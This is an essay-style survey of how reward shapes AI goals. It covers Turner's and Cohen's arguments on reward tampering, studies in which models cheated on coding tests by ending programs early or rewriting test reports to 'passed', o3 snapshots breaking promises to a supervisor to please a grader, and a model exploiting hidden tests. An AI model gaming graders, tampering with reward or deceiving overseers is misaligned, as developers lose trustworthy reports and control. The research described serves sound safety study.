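The experiments support the general claim that a correct reward can produce a wrong goal but, as Langosco and colleagues point out, they don't establish the more specific theory about mesa-optimizers. The CoinRun network might search for routes to the right, or it might just have a strong tendency to move right.

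### Choosing a plan before the reward arrives

The CoinRun agent was rewarded for collecting coins. It had an actor, which chose its actions, and a critic, or value function, which estimated future reward and helped train the actor. Langosco and colleagues found that the actor had learned to go right, while the critic gave high values to positions near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin there. When they made the wall permeable, the actor went straight through all 114 times it got that far. An actor that sought the positions the critic valued highly would have stopped at the wall or come back to it.

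That actor doesn't consult the critic as it plays. An agent that plans does consult its value function, and this gives errors in the value function a more direct influence on what it does. Byrnes describes the process in *Reward Function Design*, and it amounts to four steps:

1. The agent thinks of a plan.
2. Its learned value function estimates how good the plan is.
3. If the estimate is higher than for the alternatives, the agent carries out the plan.
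4. The reward function scores what happens, and the agent adjusts its value function to match.

The reward function scores a plan only at the last step, so it never scores a plan the agent rejects at step 2. Other plans do their damage at step 3, before the reward function scores them. If an AGI's value function favours a plan to copy the AGI to another computer or to edit its reward function, a correction afterwards comes too late.

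Byrnes gives the example of a person who avoids a highly addictive drug because they don't want to get addicted. Their reward function would score the drug highly, but their value function rates the plan of taking it as bad, so they don't take it. Suppose the drug would bring a reward of +10, and the person assigns a value of −5 to taking it and 0 to staying at home. They stay at home, so they never receive the reward that would raise the −5. If they took the drug once and its value moved halfway towards the reward, it would rise to 2.5, and they would choose the drug next time. Some people even change their reward function to match their value function. Byrnes mentions people with alcoholism who take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant.

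The example does not clearly show a conflict between the reward function and the value function. A value function estimates long-run reward, and addiction usually brings a lot of misery, so the −5 may be a good forecast of what the person's own reward function would later return. The two functions conflict only if the drug would bring more total reward, perhaps because the supply was safe and endless, and the person would still refuse it. Many people probably would. Their refusal is sensible from their own point of view, but it would be a problem for a programmer who had written the reward function and was relying on it to predict the agent's behaviour.

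Byrnes thinks that forcing the value function to match the reward more closely isn't a complete answer either, because an agent whose desires fit the reward too well would exploit the reward's mistakes.

### Reward as a cause of goals

The CoinRun agent was pursuing the right-hand side of the screen, if it was pursuing anything. Yet many people who worried about AGI, including Dewey in his 2011 paper, expected capable RL agents to pursue reward itself. Alex Turner, who had written a doctorate on RL theory and says he used to share this expectation, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that it rests on a misunderstanding.

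Turner describes a reward as an event that changes the agent. The training algorithm uses it to make certain actions more likely in certain situations, which doesn't require the agent to have any concept of reward. Turner imagines an AI that learns to put trash in a can while a person presses a button to reward it. When it succeeds, its network is processing trash and cans, so training strengthens the computations that recognise trash and pick it up. Later, the AI may discover what the button does. Turner argues that a capable agent would still leave the button alone, much as most people leave addictive drugs alone. Pressing it would make the AI more likely to press it again and less likely to put trash away, which it now cares about doing.

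Turner argues that keeping the agents that get the most reward doesn't necessarily produce agents that want reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching goals and reaching red objects as much as it favours getting reward. Turner also argues that the proofs that some RL algorithms converge to the policy with the most reward rely on conditions that don't hold in the real world, such as trying every action at least once, which would quickly lead an AI to destroy itself.

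In a 2023 note, he restricts the claim to methods that adjust the policy directly, including PPO, the algorithm that trained the CoinRun agent. He accepts that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but doesn't think any real training process leads to something like AIXI. He also expects intelligent agents to care about reward a little, as some people do, and says he had not yet analysed what happens when RL starts from a language model.

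Turner is right that the definition of RL doesn't determine what goal an agent learns, and CoinRun is a counterexample to the assumption that it does. His prediction about capable agents is less certain because it depends on the agent learning a goal about trash before it learns about the button.

Turner doubts that training produces agents that maximise the written reward, so he recommends that designers ask which habits of thought a reward will build. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues addresses a different question, which is what can happen as an agent's score on a proxy rises. The simulated agents of Singh and colleagues fit Turner's view, because the rewards that worked best for them were poor descriptions of what the researchers wanted.

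### Reward as a message

In the same year, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They consider an idealised agent, like Hutter's AIXI, that learns its goal from its observations, mainly from rewards. People send a large reward to show that something in the world is satisfactory, and the agent must work out what. It may conclude that they were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute that conclusion.

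Suppose a computer in the hospital sends the robot its rewards as numbers. After 1,000 deliveries, two explanations fit every reward. The goal could be to deliver packages, or it could be to receive high numbers from the computer. If the robot typed +10 into the computer without delivering anything, and a +10 arrived, that would be evidence against the first explanation. No reward could be evidence against the second, because every reward the robot observes is a number from the computer.

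As with Dewey's value learner, a small probability that the second explanation is right is enough to make the robot type if typing would bring in far more reward than making deliveries.

Cohen and colleagues say that this gives the agent an incentive to intervene in how it gets its reward. Their essay in The Decoder goes much further, concluding that deploying a sufficiently advanced RL agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. That conclusion also requires, for example, that the agent could get its way when people tried to stop it. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* lists among the paper's assumptions that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat a weaker opponent if winning is possible.

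The two arguments start from different assumptions:

| | Turner | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What reward does | Changes the agent, strengthening the computations that led to it | Informs the agent about its goal |
| What the agent plans for | Things that went along with reward in training, such as clean rooms | Whatever it believes the reward was for |
| How it regards tampering | As a threat to its present goals | As possibly the goal itself |
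| Which agents the argument covers | Networks trained by adjusting the policy directly | An idealised planner with a learned goal in an unknown environment |

Each argument is fairly convincing for the kind of agent it describes, so a lot depends on which kind an AGI would be. Small differences in design can determine this. Suppose a robot considers rewriting its reward function to return 1,000 every second. If it chooses plans by predicting the numbers it will receive, it will rate this plan highly. If it instead scores the predicted result with its present reward function, it will give the plan 0 because the ward would go without its medicine. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues therefore analyse when an agent has a reason to tamper in *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*.

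It also matters whether the agent keeps learning. *Two notions of a goal* points out that reward stops shaping an agent if training ends before deployment, but keeps reshaping the goals of an agent that continues to learn while acting on them. Such an agent could press the button by accident and become more inclined to press it again. Turner agrees that this is a danger early in training and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the AI understands what pressing it would do.

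### Cheating that spreads

Developers now use RL to train language models on automatically graded tasks such as programming, so researchers can look for these effects in much more capable systems. These models sometimes cheat, and *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports exploit rates from 0% to 13.9% among 13 leading models. But a model that rigs a test might be aiming for a high score, trying to finish the task, or just using a trick it has learned works. In a later post, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner argues that nearly all the known cases are specification gaming and so don't contradict his view.

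In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also showed misaligned behaviour in unrelated evaluations. They first gave a model information about ways to cheat, either in its instructions or by training it on invented documents, and then trained it with RL on programming tasks where those tricks worked. One trick ended the program before the tests could fail, and another changed the report on the tests to "passed". Golechha, Black and Bloom describe this design in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* and repeated it at the UK AI Security Institute.

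A grader that checks only whether the tests pass doesn't reward this wider behaviour. If the cheating caused it, the models had generalised from cheating to behaviour that nobody had rewarded.

Golechha and colleagues got weaker and less consistent results with four open models. When the instructions described the tricks, all four learned to cheat under most settings. When the models had only read about the tricks in about 70,000 invented documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat and the two GPT-OSS models didn't. The Olmo models' average rate of misaligned behaviour was then 5.7% to 12.8%, depending on the run. Much of this came from one test, Frame Colleague, on which the run with the 12.8% average scored 65%, compared with 2.5% to 5.5% on three others.

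In two of the four models, reading the documents raised the rate of misaligned behaviour before any RL, which Anthropic had not found, so cheating can't fully explain the misalignment in those models. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat, and sometimes found new ways to do so, without becoming broadly misaligned. Cheating does seem to lead to wider misbehaviour in some cases, but this depends on details of training that researchers don't yet understand well.

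### Testing whether a model seeks its score

As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that cares about the developers' wishes and a model that cares only about the grader behave identically. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of Python code, and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred a different style. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The measure is the difference in how often the copies use the first style:

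gap = rate when the grader prefers it − rate when the other party prefers it

If the first copy uses the style 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The comparison includes a second party because a model that believed only that the grader liked a style might assume users liked it too and adopt it for their sake.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models, each of which they had trained to please one particular party. On a set of short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model served. They also tried it on a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat. That version's average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

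The main test used several snapshots of OpenAI's o3 taken during long RL training to improve its abilities. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later snapshots generally sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. Their preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

A second experiment looked at honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but it needed the tool to complete its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

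| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot still kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so a developer who tested it under that belief would have been reassured. None of these snapshots had received safety training, and the results don't show how the o3 model that OpenAI released would behave.

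Other evidence suggests that more recent models also take their graders into account. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's writing mentioned grading. They also cite a test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

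These findings fit neither side of the 2022 argument exactly. Cohen and colleagues predicted that much more advanced agents would try to take over the process that produces their rewards, and the o3 snapshots did not try to do this. Turner counts an agent as a reward optimiser only if it would reliably choose reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. The promise experiment can't show that, because the model believed the grader rewarded completing the task. But the late snapshot's concern for the grader outweighed what it believed OpenAI's leadership wanted, so it is hard to call that concern a weak, secondary motive.

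Turner has since said that he considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022. The robot that puts away trash starts with no thoughts about reward that training could strengthen, but a language model has already been trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before its RL begins. He still predicts that ordinary RL won't, by itself, produce a model that reliably prefers the score to the task.

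Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants approval as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make similar motives plausible, including a desire for influence after deployment. More training may not remove any of these motives. If developers penalise a model for breaking promises, it might come to value honesty or only learn that this grader penalises broken promises, and it would earn the same reward either way.

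## Language models: broad ability before any reward function (2018–2026)

Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model can usually write programs, translate and answer exam questions. It has learned most of this by predicting text, without a reward. Language models are therefore the main test of the claim that general intelligence requires a reward signal.

### Predicting the next word

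Developers begin by pretraining a network on an enormous collection of text. At each position the network gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training algorithm adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct token, so a probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39. A network that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8 every time.

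Learning grammar lowers a language model's loss considerably, but lowering it further requires other knowledge. After "Nairobi is the capital of", grammar suggests a place name, but predicting "Kenya" requires geography. Predicting the last line of a worked sum requires arithmetic. *Reward is enough* argued that an agent acquires abilities that are not directly rewarded because it needs them to get reward for something else. Pretraining works in much the same way, with prediction error in place of reward.

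The pretraining objective is explicitly specified, since a programmer can write the loss in a line or two of code. But it isn't a reward for acting, because the model's predictions don't affect the text it reads next, which comes from the document. Pretraining would therefore never encourage a model to make an odd prediction now so that the rest of the document is easier to predict. The loss also contains nothing about what people want from the model, so the model's behaviour depends much more on the text its developers choose than on the loss.

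### What pretrained models could do

OpenAI's first GPT model, in 2018, needed further training on labelled examples for each task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) showed that a much larger model, GPT-3, could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. GPT-3 answered trivia questions, translated text, and got about 80% of three-digit additions right. People trying to tell its short news articles from human ones were right only 52% of the time. But it was unreliable, and got only about 9% of five-digit additions right.

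OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 contains the best evidence on how much of a model's knowledge comes from pretraining. On multiple-choice exam questions, the pretrained model averaged 73.7%, and the version further trained with human feedback averaged 74.0%. This shows that a system can acquire knowledge across many subjects before it is trained with any reward function. It doesn't show that pretraining produces AGI, because multiple-choice questions don't test whether a model can carry out a long project.

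### Where reward came in

A pretrained model continues text, which often isn't what its user wants. If asked how to treat a burn, it may add three more questions, as a web forum page might. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers written by people, then had people rank the model's own answers. They trained a reward model on the rankings, as with the backflipping robot, and used RL to train the language model to score well under it. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

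For the largest model, this RL stage took less than 2% as much computation as pretraining. The reward mostly made the model use its abilities as people wanted. Developers had good practical reasons to add it, but the model already had broad abilities by then, which counts against the view that reward must come first.

### Answers a program can check

RL took on a larger role when developers began rewarding answers that a program can check. OpenAI released o1, a model trained with large-scale RL to reason before answering, in September 2024 but published few details. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which includes an experimental model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek applied RL directly to a pretrained model, without first giving it human examples of reasoning to imitate. Training repeated four steps:

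1. The model writes 16 answers to a question, each with its reasoning.
2. A program gives each answer a reward for being correct and a reward for following the required format. It compares mathematical answers with a key and runs computer code against tests.
3. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. The algorithm makes the words in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely.

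Suppose all 16 answers have the right format and four are correct. The correct ones get an advantage of about +1.73 and the others −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives an earlier figure of 71.0%. When the model answered each question 16 times and DeepSeek took the most common answer, the score was 86.7%, far above the average score of human competitors. The model also began to write longer answers, check its work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek did not specifically reward any of these habits. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

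R1-Zero is strong evidence that a simple, explicit reward can greatly improve a language model, but poor evidence that reward alone creates reasoning, because DeepSeek had pretrained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this data included a lot of mathematics, code and examples of reasoning, which let the model produce plausible solutions for RL to select from.

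### One attempt or a thousand

R1-Zero's gains raise the question of whether RL teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more likely to use solutions it could already produce. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) calls the first creation and the second elicitation, and points out that a training method's name doesn't determine which one it achieves.

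In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish whether reinforcement learning (RL) gives models new abilities or makes them use existing ones more reliably. They gave models many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. For example, a pretrained, or "base", model might have a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt, while after RL it always solves 50 of them and never solves the rest. RL would then raise the one-attempt score from 2% to 50%, but with 256 attempts per problem, the base model would solve about 99 problems and the RL model still only 50.

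Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. RL models did better with one attempt, but base models caught up and then overtook them, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its RL version when each had 128 attempts. On AIME, the base model could solve almost all the problems that the RL model could.

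Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. In one set of 25 problems that the base model had answered correctly, 24 had at least one valid solution. They also measured perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss, which is lower for text the model is more likely to write. The RL model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, so the base model was already likely to write them, but this test used only two problems.

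Imitating a stronger model widened the range of problems a model could solve. But the stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had itself been trained with RL, so this isn't a clear example of learning without reward.

### Gains from random rewards

Two months later, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) published *Spurious Rewards*, for which they trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B model with rewards that carried little or no information about which answers were right. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

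| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own 64 answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so Shao and colleagues looked for an existing behavior that training might have strengthened. Before RL, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run the code. Those solutions were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After RL with any of the uninformative rewards, the model used code in about 90% or more of its solutions. Most models from other families gained little from such rewards or got worse.

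Researchers don't agree on how a random reward could strengthen a model's habit. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which limits how much one update can change a word's probability relative to its old value. With a limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, so clipping may favour what the model already tends to do. Chen, Li and colleagues calculated in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) that this bias is too small to be a useful learning signal. They also found gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen-Math family.

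Others suspect contamination, meaning that the model's pretraining data included test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) supports this explanation, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that random rewards lead a model to retrieve stored answers. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. On an uncontaminated test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues' results fit this, since uninformative rewards changed the score on the newer AIME 2025 by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

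The effect of random rewards also depends on the training questions and the model's stage of development. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) report that random rewards can help on a narrow set of questions the model already tends to answer correctly, but hurt performance when the questions are varied. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested a model at several points during pretraining. Early on, neither correct nor random rewards helped much. Correct rewards began to help later, and random rewards later still, but only in some runs. Whatever the mechanism, a higher score after RL doesn't by itself show that the model learned anything from the reward.

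### Whether RL can reach new problems

There is a mathematical reason to expect RL to favour what a model can already do. As Clay and colleagues describe it, a common form of RL maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model:

objective = expected reward / c − KL divergence from the original model

The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward / c) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If c is 0.2 and a correct answer earns 1, its probability grows by a factor of about 148 relative to a wrong answer's. A model that originally had a 1% chance of being correct would now have a 60% chance, but an original chance of one in a billion would rise only to about one in seven million.

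Developers can loosen this limit. Some leave out the penalty, and DeepSeek replaced the "original" model with the latest one every 400 steps, so small changes could accumulate. But a model still has to produce a correct answer before the algorithm can reward it. Clay and colleagues tested this by training models to produce a particular film quotation, rewarding only the whole phrase. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, while one that produced it about 0.5% of the time never learned to.

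They also found that reward shaping, which gives partial credit for getting closer to the target, can teach behaviour that the original model almost never shows. For a mathematics problem, they had a language model award credit for each of five parts of the solution. RL can therefore create new abilities, but in these experiments writing the reward required knowing a lot about the answer, and nobody can write such a reward for an unsolved problem.

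*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a teacher to get around the same obstacle. In each of three rounds, the researchers found problems near the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then trained it with ordinary RL. The share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RL alone lowered it by 0.5 points. The models may have learned the new solution methods from the teacher, so this is better evidence for combining imitation with reward than for reward alone.

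Two other papers argue that ordinary RL does extend what a model can solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems during training and found that some became solvable for the first time. These gains don't show up in the total number of solvable problems, which fell because even more stopped being solvable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how practice on solvable problems could make harder ones solvable. If a solution takes 50 steps and a model gets each right 80% of the time, it will complete all 50 about once in 70,000 attempts. At 98% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. The model can then solve a problem that it would almost certainly have failed in a thousand attempts before, without having learned a new kind of step.

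This example suggests that the distinction between eliciting and creating an ability depends partly on how many attempts one allows. Calling an ability "already there" means little in practice if it appears once in 70,000 tries.

Still, most of the measured gains look like better use of existing abilities. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, compared 20 published RL models with the models they started from. Where the starting model often ran out of space before answering, most of the change came from finishing more or fewer answers within the limit. Where it had enough space, the RL model was mainly more reliable. After subtracting problems that only the starting model could solve, problems that only the RL model could solve gave a net gain of at most 2.1 percentage points. Of 144 physics problems that seemed to be new successes, only 3.5% held up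 on further checking.

But Yang's starting models could already reason at length, and several had learned from reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. For those, the comparison measures what more RL adds to a model that has already benefited indirectly from RL. The largest starting model had 32 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the strongest models.

Work on how models choose words also suggests that RL changes fairly little. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) had a base model write answers but substituted the RL-trained model's preferred word wherever the two models' preferences differed, at roughly 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain from RL, though a few word choices can matter a great deal. Evidence from inside the networks is mixed. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RL changed a model's final choice of words without reshaping how it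 represented arithmetic errors, while *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features related to reasoning that seemed to arise during RL.

Most of these experiments use problems with short answers, and results could differ for agents that use tools over many steps. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) notes that models might almost never find successful sequences of actions without further training. But it also reports that post-trained models benefit less from extra attempts than their base models do.

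Both sides of this dispute start from models that could already do a lot before RL. The case for reward is stronger on reliability. A model that is right once in 256 attempts is useful only to somebody who can recognise the right answer, and a machine working alone for weeks would need to be right much more often. RL is a proven way to make models right more often, but nobody has shown that it is the only way.

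### Rewards written in words

A program can check a sum but not whether an essay is thoughtful or medical advice is kind. *DeepSeek-R1* cites writing as a task for which a reliable reward is hard to build. For such tasks, developers can describe what they want in ordinary language and have another model grade the output.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced an early version in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model used it to criticise and revise its own answers. A model then compared pairs of answers, applying one principle at a time. A reward model learned from these choices, and RL used its scores as the reward. People still labelled comparisons for helpfulness, but the model's choices replaced human labels for harmlessness.

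A rubric is usually more specific, with a separate list of criteria for each question. Gunjal and colleagues (2025) used such lists to train models on medical and scientific questions in *Rubrics as Rewards*. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted average:

reward = Σ wᵢ·cᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here cᵢ is 1 if the grader decides that an answer meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion. Suppose a patient asks a hospital's chatbot about a fever after surgery. The rubric gives 5 points for telling the patient to ring the ward, 3 for asking about the wound and 2 for using plain language. An answer that meets the first and last criteria scores 0.7. If another grader thinks the language is too technical, the same answer scores 0.5.

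A rubric is best described as an explicit statement of the goal inside a learned reward function. The designers write the criteria and weights in advance, and anybody can read them. But the score also depends on the grader, which learned from data what "plain language" means, so changing the grader may change the reward function even if the rubric stays the same. The kitchen robot's cleanliness score also needed a detector to interpret camera images, but a rubric-based score depends far more on its learned part.

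Stating grading criteria in words weakens one old argument against specifying goals. Millidge objected that programmers can't write code for concepts that a machine hasn't learned yet. A language model has already learned from human writing what plain language is, so a designer can specify it with those two words. Similarly, even if human values are too complex to define briefly, a short description may be enough for a model that has learned what people usually mean.

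The description may still be imprecise. A constitution might call for honesty and kindness without specifying how to trade one off against the other. *Constitutional AI* gave the grader one randomly chosen principle at a time, so the trade-off came from many separate judgements rather than from a written rule. Anthropic's much longer constitution of January 2026 gives reasons for its guidance, which should settle more cases, but still leaves a lot to the model's judgement.

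The grader's mistakes matter more as training continues. If a grader accepts one bad answer in 100 because it sounds confident, the error is small in a test, but RL makes whatever the grader accepts more common, so confident bad answers could spread. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had found that models exploited them during large-scale RL. For general questions, where it had no program to check the answers, it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps. Some of those preferences came from a language model that compared each pair of answers four times. Written criteria make a reward easier to read and correct, but training still optimises a proxy.

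### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard RL textbook and *Reward is enough*, thinks language models lack a real goal, which he considers essential to intelligence. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that predicting the next word doesn't qualify because it doesn't involve changing the world. He accepted John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. In his view, a system without a goal has no basis for judging one action better than another. He also argued that language models learn what people would say, and that their training doesn't let them try actions and learn from the results.

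This objection is partly about definitions. If intelligence means achieving goals, a pure predictor can't be intelligent however many exams it passes. As with Legg and Hutter's measure, that conclusion follows from the definition and isn't evidence about what a predictor can do. A pretrained model can also produce goal-directed behaviour. Choosing moves that work towards winning helps a model continue the record of a chess game between experts, and a program connected to the model can play those moves in a real game.

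Sutton's practical point is stronger. Text records what people did and said, so a system that learns only from text has no way to find out that they were wrong. Patel suggested that imitation could give a model a good starting point for RL, and mentioned models' success on mathematical olympiad problems. Sutton replied that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is very different from learning how the physical world behaves. R1-Zero's results therefore don't fully refute his point, because its reward came from problems with known answers. Sutton and David Silver have proposed agents that learn mainly from their own experience, with rewards based on what happens in the world.

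### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, agrees that a system can make predictions without goals, but he regards this as an advantage. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions without trying to change it. Its world model would generate theories to explain the data, and an inference system would use them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The Scientist AI would treat a sentence in its training data as evidence that somebody wrote it, not as evidence that it is true.

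The Scientist AI would also track competing theories. Suppose people use it to check another AI's plans and block any plan with more than a 1% chance of serious harm. Under one theory, which has a probability of 0.9, the chance of harm is 0.1%. Under another, which has a probability of 0.1, it is 20%. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would allow the plan. The Scientist AI would block it, because the average weighted by probability is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20%, or about 2.1%.

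A Scientist AI that matched people across most intellectual tasks would be a clear counterexample to the claim that general intelligence needs reward. Bengio's group does use the word "reward" in one of its training methods, for a score that sets how often a network should generate each theory. But that score would measure how well a theory explains the data, not how well an action turned out.

The proposal is a research plan and doesn't yet show that such a system would work. The system would also be easy to misuse. Somebody could repeatedly ask it which action is most likely to make them money and connect its answers to a program that carries out those actions. The combination would be an agent, with a goal supplied by the person asking. Bengio and colleagues recognise this risk, and preventing it would require other safeguards. Even the safety check requires people to decide what counts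 as serious harm and to justify the 1% limit. The Scientist AI would have no reward function, but its users would still face some of the difficulty of specifying what they want.

### Claims of AGI in late 2026

Some people in the industry think language models are already general. *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, in R&D World, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said earlier in 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there". He expected AGI within a couple of years and thought its abilities would still be uneven. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, he said he personally thought AGI had arrived, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company NVIDIA, said the same.

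Neither man gave a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). But Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 make the claim hard to dismiss. In this test, a system has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions, and 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning between requests. The ability to infer goals is close to what Sutton says language models lack, although the test environments are much simpler than the physical world.

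Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Australian specialists dispute the claim, and Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, points out that the meaning of "AGI" has shifted. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had already objected to the idea that AGI was close, calling language models "deeply flawed imitators".

Even if Astra is an AGI, it doesn't show that general intelligence can arise without reward. Before Astra's release, R&D World quoted Brockman as saying that better pretraining speeds up the later stage in which a model tries ideas and learns from its mistakes. That stage sounds like RL, and OpenAI has not released a version of Astra without it for comparison. The broad abilities of earlier pretrained models are still good evidence that reward need not come first. It is an open question whether prediction alone could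 produce AGI, and developers have little commercial reason to find out, since adding rewards makes their models more useful.

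## Reward functions proposed for agents that learn by acting (2022–2026)

Some prominent researchers expect AGI to come from agents that learn mainly by acting rather than from models that learn mainly from text. Such an agent has nothing to aim for until its designers give it a reward or a cost. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, would hardwire a fixed cost. David Silver and Richard Sutton would have a network build a reward for each user from measurements of the world. Steven Byrnes agrees with all three that the most powerful AI will eventually learn this way, but he thinks either proposal would produce a machine that doesn't care whether people live or die.

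### LeCun's hardwired cost

LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent that tries to keep a cost low over the long run, which is equivalent to keeping a reward high. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, collects the paper's passages on where this cost comes from.

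A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts the states that different actions would lead to. The intrinsic cost module, which is "hard-wired (immutable, non trainable)", scores each state's discomfort with a single number. A trainable critic learns to predict future discomfort. The agent searches for the actions with the lowest cost.

Suppose the hospital robot's battery is at 15%. Going straight to the charger has an intrinsic cost of 2, because the robot has to turn back, and the critic predicts a further cost of 1. Finishing the delivery first has an intrinsic cost of 1, but the critic has learned to predict a further 6, because robots in this position often run flat. The robot goes to the charger because that has a total cost of 3, compared with 7 for finishing the delivery first.

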